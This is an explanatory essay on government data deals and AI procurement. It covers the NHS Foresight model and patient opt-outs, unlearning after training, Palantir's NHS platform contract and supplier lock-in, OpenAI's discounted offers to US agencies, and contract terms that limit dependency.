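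The national version was far larger. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* describes more than 10 billion medical events, dated from November 2018 to December 2023. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied computing power for NHS England's secure platform without seeing the data or the model.

Foresight's training data included the GP records collected for COVID-19 purposes. These left out patients who had told their GP not to share their records, but medConfidential reports that the NHS did not apply the separate national opt-out to pandemic uses. So a person who used only the national opt-out in 2021 could still have been included.

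HDR UK and NHS England announced the model in May 2025. Family doctors objected, and their joint committee on computing asked NHS England to stop the work and refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office. NHS England replied that privacy was central to the project, and paused the work in early June while its data protection officer investigated.

Members of the public had helped to review and approve the project, but through HDR UK's own process. medConfidential, which complained to the ICO, found no sign in published minutes that NHS England's independent data advisers had examined the project beforehand. NHS England then sent those advisers the other projects HDR UK had approved that were waiting to start. The advisers declined to support most of them at first, but later accepted eight after changes, with a warning to keep to COVID-19 purposes.

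The ICO's view is known mainly from medConfidential, whose complaint it did not uphold. The group says the ICO decided that NHS England was the data controller and HDR UK was not, and accepted that Foresight was a COVID-19 project. In September 2025 the ICO withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England when someone requested it.

Foresight was still paused after its researchers published a preprint in August 2026, according to medConfidential. The preprint says they had trained several versions of the model and measured how well these predicted outcomes related to COVID-19, but had not asked to export the results from the platform before the pause began. NHS England's case study nevertheless says the model "demonstrates significant potential benefits". The collective case for using everyone's records depends on benefits like these, but nobody outside the project has been able to check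 them for Foresight.

### Withdrawing after a model has been trained

Before training, the data holder can honor a withdrawal simply by deleting the person's row. Training adjusts millions of numbers inside the model a little at a time, and each number reflects many patients. The trained model therefore has no individual row to delete, although it may still be able to reproduce parts of some records.

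The developer can leave the person out of the next version, which does nothing about the current one. It can retrain the model from scratch without them, which works but may cost as much as the original training. Or it can plan ahead by splitting the data into separate parts, training a small model on each and combining their answers, as Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed in *Machine Unlearning* (2021). With ten equal parts, removing one patient means retraining about a tenth of the system. Each small model is trained on less data, however, so the predictions may be worse, especially for rare diseases.

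The law requires less than this. Under the UK GDPR, withdrawing consent does not make earlier uses of the data unlawful, and a research project can refuse to erase data if erasure would seriously harm the research. A fair notice should therefore tell people when it will be too late to opt out. NHS England's Advisory Group on Data (2025) suggested that the leaflet for a study of deaths among former footballers explain the point in the analysis after which nobody could opt out.

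Where a model is kept also affects whether it can be deleted. NHS England could delete every copy of Foresight, because the model has never left its platform. It could not delete a model that a company had taken away and built into its products. medConfidential proposes letting only findings leave the platform, such as which patients do better on a particular drug. One person's withdrawal would hardly change such a finding, and their medical history would not be in it.

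## Dependency after signing, and the contract terms that limit it

Governments can find it as hard to leave a supplier as patients find it to withdraw their records. By the time a contract comes up for renewal, staff have built their work around the product and may have no replacement ready. Palantir, an American data company, started working in England's health service in 2020 with a COVID-19 trial that cost £1. In November 2026 the British government announced that it would keep the company there until 2029, although two parliamentary committees had urged the government to stop using it sooner.

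### How a cheap start becomes lock-in

Lock-in usually builds up through ordinary work. Staff learn one product and write their own reports and instructions for it. Engineers connect it to appointments, payroll and other systems, and would have to rebuild each connection for a new supplier. Records may be in a format that only the current supplier's software reads well. The people who ran the old system retire or change jobs, so the government loses the skill to run a replacement, or even to judge a rival's bid.

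All this lets the supplier charge more at renewal. Suppose a rival offers a three-year contract at £10 million a year, and switching would cost £6 million in new connections, retraining and delays. The current supplier can charge just under £12 million a year and still be cheaper than switching. If the ministry has left too little time to run a tender, it has no rival offer to compare, and the supplier can ask for even more.

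The customers who gain most from a product can also be the most dependent on its supplier. Matt Hennessy, the chief data officer for the NHS in Greater Manchester, told MPs in June 2026 that hospitals that used to rely on spreadsheets benefit from Palantir's all-in-one product but have little to fall back on (Health and Social Care Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). Places that built their systems from several suppliers' parts, he said, can replace one part at a time.

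### From a £1 trial to a national platform

The NHS pays Palantir for its software and did not trade patients' records for it. Palantir processes the data on NHS England's instructions. The £1 trial was for the COVID-19 Datastore, which combined health data so that officials could follow the pandemic, and a £23 million deal followed. *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029* (Hegarty, 2026) reports that the campaign group Foxglove says it successfully challenged secret agreements behind the datastore.

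In November 2023 a group of companies led by Palantir won the contract for the Federated Data Platform, which links data that hospitals keep in separate systems, such as waiting lists, free beds and operating schedules. *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026) puts the contract's value at up to £330 million over seven years. Computer Weekly gives up to £360 million over five years, or £480 million with an extension. The reason for the difference is unclear.

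The MP Ben Coleman accused Palantir of bidding low and giving free advice to win public contracts that customers then cannot leave. The government replied, in Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2026), that any supplier could bid for the platform and that several assessors judged the bids against clear criteria. Palantir therefore didn't get the later contract automatically after the £1 trial, though three years of work on NHS data must have helped it write a good bid.

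The platform contract had a first term of three years, ending in early 2027, with options to extend by two years, then one, then one more. NHS England had to give 90 days' notice to leave, so it had to decide by December 2026. But the original tender had taken over 15 months. To have a new supplier ready by March 2027 on the same timetable, officials would have had to start around the end of 2025.

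NHS England was encouraging more hospitals to join. In its October 2025 planning guidance, it said that all hospitals should start using the platform by 2028/29, well after the first chance to leave. Officials later said this was not compulsory and that hospitals with better tools could keep them.

The NHS was also losing the people it would need to move off the platform. The government had told the boards that plan local services to cut their costs by about half, and Hennessy said skilled staff had taken voluntary redundancy. Ayub Bhayat, the official in charge of the platform, accepted that there would be fewer digital staff.

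### What the platform has achieved

By June 2026, 139 hospital trusts were using the platform. Preet Kaur Gill, then the minister responsible, told MPs that it had helped 100,000 patients have procedures. An earlier minister had forecast benefits of up to £2.4 billion over time. Bhayat said the NHS had used the platform to set up vaccination programmes within weeks.

It is much less clear how many of those patients would have been treated anyway. Foxglove quotes NHS England's warning that its before-and-after figures for operating theatres cannot establish cause and effect. Hospitals were also recovering from the pandemic, so many would have done more operations even without new software. Hennessy added that a hospital can shorten its waiting list by removing people who have died or already had treatment, which does not get anyone else seen sooner.

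Foxglove investigated and found that a third of trusts using the platform's tools were doing fewer operations than before. This is also a before-and-after comparison, so it cannot prove that the tools failed.

The Health Foundation, a charity, studied OPTICA, one of the platform's tools, which helps staff plan when patients can go home. According to a letter from the Office for Statistics Regulation, the charity found no measurable improvement in discharges at the trusts using it. HSJ's *Watchdog warns NHSE over FDP effectiveness claims* reports that the regulator told NHS England and the health department to make their claims about the platform more accurate.

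Imperial College London is running an independent evaluation, but NHS England awarded the evaluation contract only in February 2026, and the final report is due in 2029. A government that wants evidence for a renewal decision has to commission the study early enough for it to finish before the notice date.

### The 2026 decision

In summer 2026 the Commons science and health committees urged ministers to leave the contract in 2027. The health committee cited public mistrust and disputed benefits, and argued that other tools could do the same job, according to Healthcare Management's *Government urged to drop Palantir's Federated Data Platform*. Greater Manchester's health board already had a system that Hennessy said could match anything Palantir offered it. The system also included family doctors' records. Hospitals there still used some of the Federated Data Platform's tools.

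Ministers concluded that removing Palantir would be "too disruptive", according to a *Financial Times* report cited by Marsden (2026) in *Palantir’s controversial NHS contract*. The newspaper said their review had found it impractical to replace the company within four months. In *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir’s NHS contract*, Hegarty (2026) objects that they did not have to replace it that quickly, because Palantir must keep supporting the service for up to 24 months if the NHS ends the contract.

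That is a strong objection to the four-month argument, but leaving would still have interrupted development. Rob Thompson, the NHS's chief digital officer, told MPs that the NHS would have to stop developing the old platform so that the new one could catch up. Palantir's support would have kept the existing tools running without improving them.

On 16 November the health minister James Frith announced that Palantir's contract would end in March 2029, calling the extension "a bridge, not the destination". A new tender will start in the second half of 2027 and take about 18 months. If it starts in July, the NHS will have roughly three months to move to the winner's system before Palantir's contract ends. If it starts after September, it will finish after the contract has ended. The NHS could then find it very convenient to use the contract's two remaining one-year options.

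Frith did not say whether Palantir may bid again. Hegarty reports that Palantir's chief lobbyist told MPs the company would use the extra time to prepare for future contracts.

### OpenAI's offers to American agencies

In August 2025 GSA, the US government's central purchasing agency, announced that OpenAI would supply ChatGPT Enterprise to federal agencies for $1 each for a year. The successor agreement runs from October 2026 to the end of 2028 and also covers state, local and tribal governments, so about 23 million workers are eligible. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), the licence is free instead of $15 per user per month, and usage costs half the normal price.

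Neither announcement asks for citizens' records in return, and OpenAI says it does not train its models on data from ChatGPT Enterprise.

Under the new offer, an agency's bill rises with use. For example, an agency with 10,000 staff whose usage would cost $3 million a year at full price would now pay $1.5 million. If normal prices returned in 2029, it would pay $3 million for usage and $1.8 million for licences, more than three times as much for the same work. OpenAI has not announced its prices for 2029.

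The offer has no minimum commitment, so an agency can leave at any time, but it may not want to. According to OpenAI, Georgia's revenue department now digitises a tax form in 15 minutes instead of up to two weeks. The department would be reluctant to go back. The US health department planned to keep using Claude after its $1 deal ended.

### The cost of saying no

A government also harms people when it refuses a useful tool for fear of becoming dependent on it. Patients wait longer if a hospital keeps planning operations from spreadsheets, and a British replacement that arrives in five years will not help them. Thompson argued that governments routinely change technology suppliers. Gill pointed out that the housing ministry had already left Palantir, which had supplied software for the scheme that housed Ukrainian refugees.

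Competition between suppliers also limits dependency. GSA invited other AI companies to follow OpenAI's lead, and an agency that only uses a chatbot to draft letters can switch to a rival in weeks. But competition protects a customer much less once switching is expensive. A ministry can reasonably accept a cheap chatbot on standard terms, but it needs a tested exit plan before anyone depends on a system that schedules the country's operations.

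*The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) examined products labelled "sovereign" from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI. It found that these products often change how a country depends on the companies without ending that dependence. It advises governments to look for more choice without giving up the most capable models.

### Terms that protect the data

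A **purpose limit** lists what the supplier may do with the records and forbids everything else. It stops a company that received records for a kidney app from using them to develop an unrelated product. The limit fails if the list includes something as broad as "improving services", or if nobody independent checks how the records are used.

NHS England's privacy assessment for the NHS platform said that its own staff could access an area holding identifiable data, but didn't mention that outside engineers could too. The National Data Guardian reported that many members of the public had complained. Officials said that all access was logged and time-limited, but the team that audits it is part of NHS England, and an outside auditor would be more convincing. The surest limit is to exclude the records from the agreement, as Zambia's health minister says his country's revised deal with the United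 States does for individual health data.

**A ban on training** keeps records and staff prompts out of the supplier's next model. It should be in the contract, because a company can change its general policy. Even with a ban, the supplier can learn from how people use the product, as OpenAI may in Estonia's schools. Nigel Shadbolt, who chairs the Open Data Institute, told MPs that Palantir would have learned a great deal about how the NHS works. Martin Wrigley, an MP, said the contract gives Palantir all rights to this "know-how". A government that wants a share of those rights has to ask for it before signing.

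A good deletion clause sets a deadline, covers backups and lets the government inspect. Without one, the company may keep everything, as Pfizer may keep the data it received from Israel. Even with a good clause, compliance is hard to verify, and deletion does not undo training already done on the data. Keeping the data on a state-controlled platform and checking what is exported is therefore safer.

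A **non-exclusive contract** lets other companies use the same data, which preserves competition. But the first company keeps its head start, as DeepMind did after training on Moorfields' eye scans. One firm can also have exclusive use in practice if competitors' software does not work on its platform. Shadbolt said that other companies do not yet have a real chance to offer rival tools inside Palantir's system, so the contract should guarantee them access.

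### Terms that protect the service

The contract can require the supplier to keep the product running, give about a year's notice before withdrawing it, and help the customer move to a replacement. It can also cap the price at renewal, which would limit the increase that OpenAI's customers might face in 2029. Palantir's 24 months of support is a useful example, though ministers have to be willing to use it.

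No company can promise to disobey its own government, as the June 2026 shutdown of Claude Mythos showed. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Microsoft and Amazon have promised to challenge in court any order to suspend their European services. A legal challenge may take months, so a hospital also needs a backup system that it has already tested.

The customer must be able to export its data in a format that other software can read. In July 2025 the health minister Karin Smyth said that the NHS contract had exit terms designed to reduce lock-in, according to Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2025). The NHS also owns its "canonical data model", a standard way of recording information such as dates and diagnoses across all hospitals.

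To switch suppliers, a hospital would have to move more than its data. Palantir's software has its own way of representing how patients, beds and operations relate to one another, and NHS staff have built tools on top of it. Hennessy compared the platform to a bank vault: a customer can take its valuables to another bank, but has to leave behind the vault's tools, which it may not fully understand. Shadbolt advised the NHS to get a warranty that its data model contains none of the supplier's intellectual property. A contract could also require a yearly test in which another company rebuilds one working tool from the exported files.

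### Terms on money and public control

**Benefit sharing.** If the state takes a share of later earnings, it doesn't have to price the data before anyone knows its value. But it can still receive nothing if the product fails, if the company reports no profit, or if it is paid in shares that lose their value, as happened to the NHS trusts that backed Sensyne. A fixed yearly fee plus a percentage of sales is safer than a share of profits, because sales are harder to reduce through accounting.

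**Publication and legislative approval.** Publishing the contract lets other governments copy its best terms and lets the public check what officials say about it. But publication after signing comes too late to change anything, and companies will ask to black out the price. A vote in parliament gives the public a say earlier, but it takes time and does not guarantee good terms. Iceland's parliament, for example, passed a law that failed to protect a patient's daughter. In an emergency, ministers could sign first on condition that the deal expires after six months unless parliament approves it, an arrangement that would have suited the £1 trial.

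### Rewriting a weak clause

The first version here is invented, but it resembles DeepMind's promise to British scientists.

> **Before:** The Supplier will endeavour to give the Ministry priority access to its latest models.

> The Supplier shall give the Ministry access to each new model no later than it gives any commercial customer access. It shall give 12 months' written notice before withdrawing any model the Ministry uses. If access stops sooner for any reason, including a government order, the Supplier shall stop using the Ministry's records that day, and shall delete them within 30 days unless access resumes.

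The new clause replaces "priority" with a date that a court can check. It also lets the company use the records only while the ministry has access to the technology, even if the company is not to blame for an interruption. The company would probably want more in return, and might refuse to withdraw a model it had already trained on the records. The ministry could protect itself further by supplying the records in monthly instalments, which it could stop without going to court.
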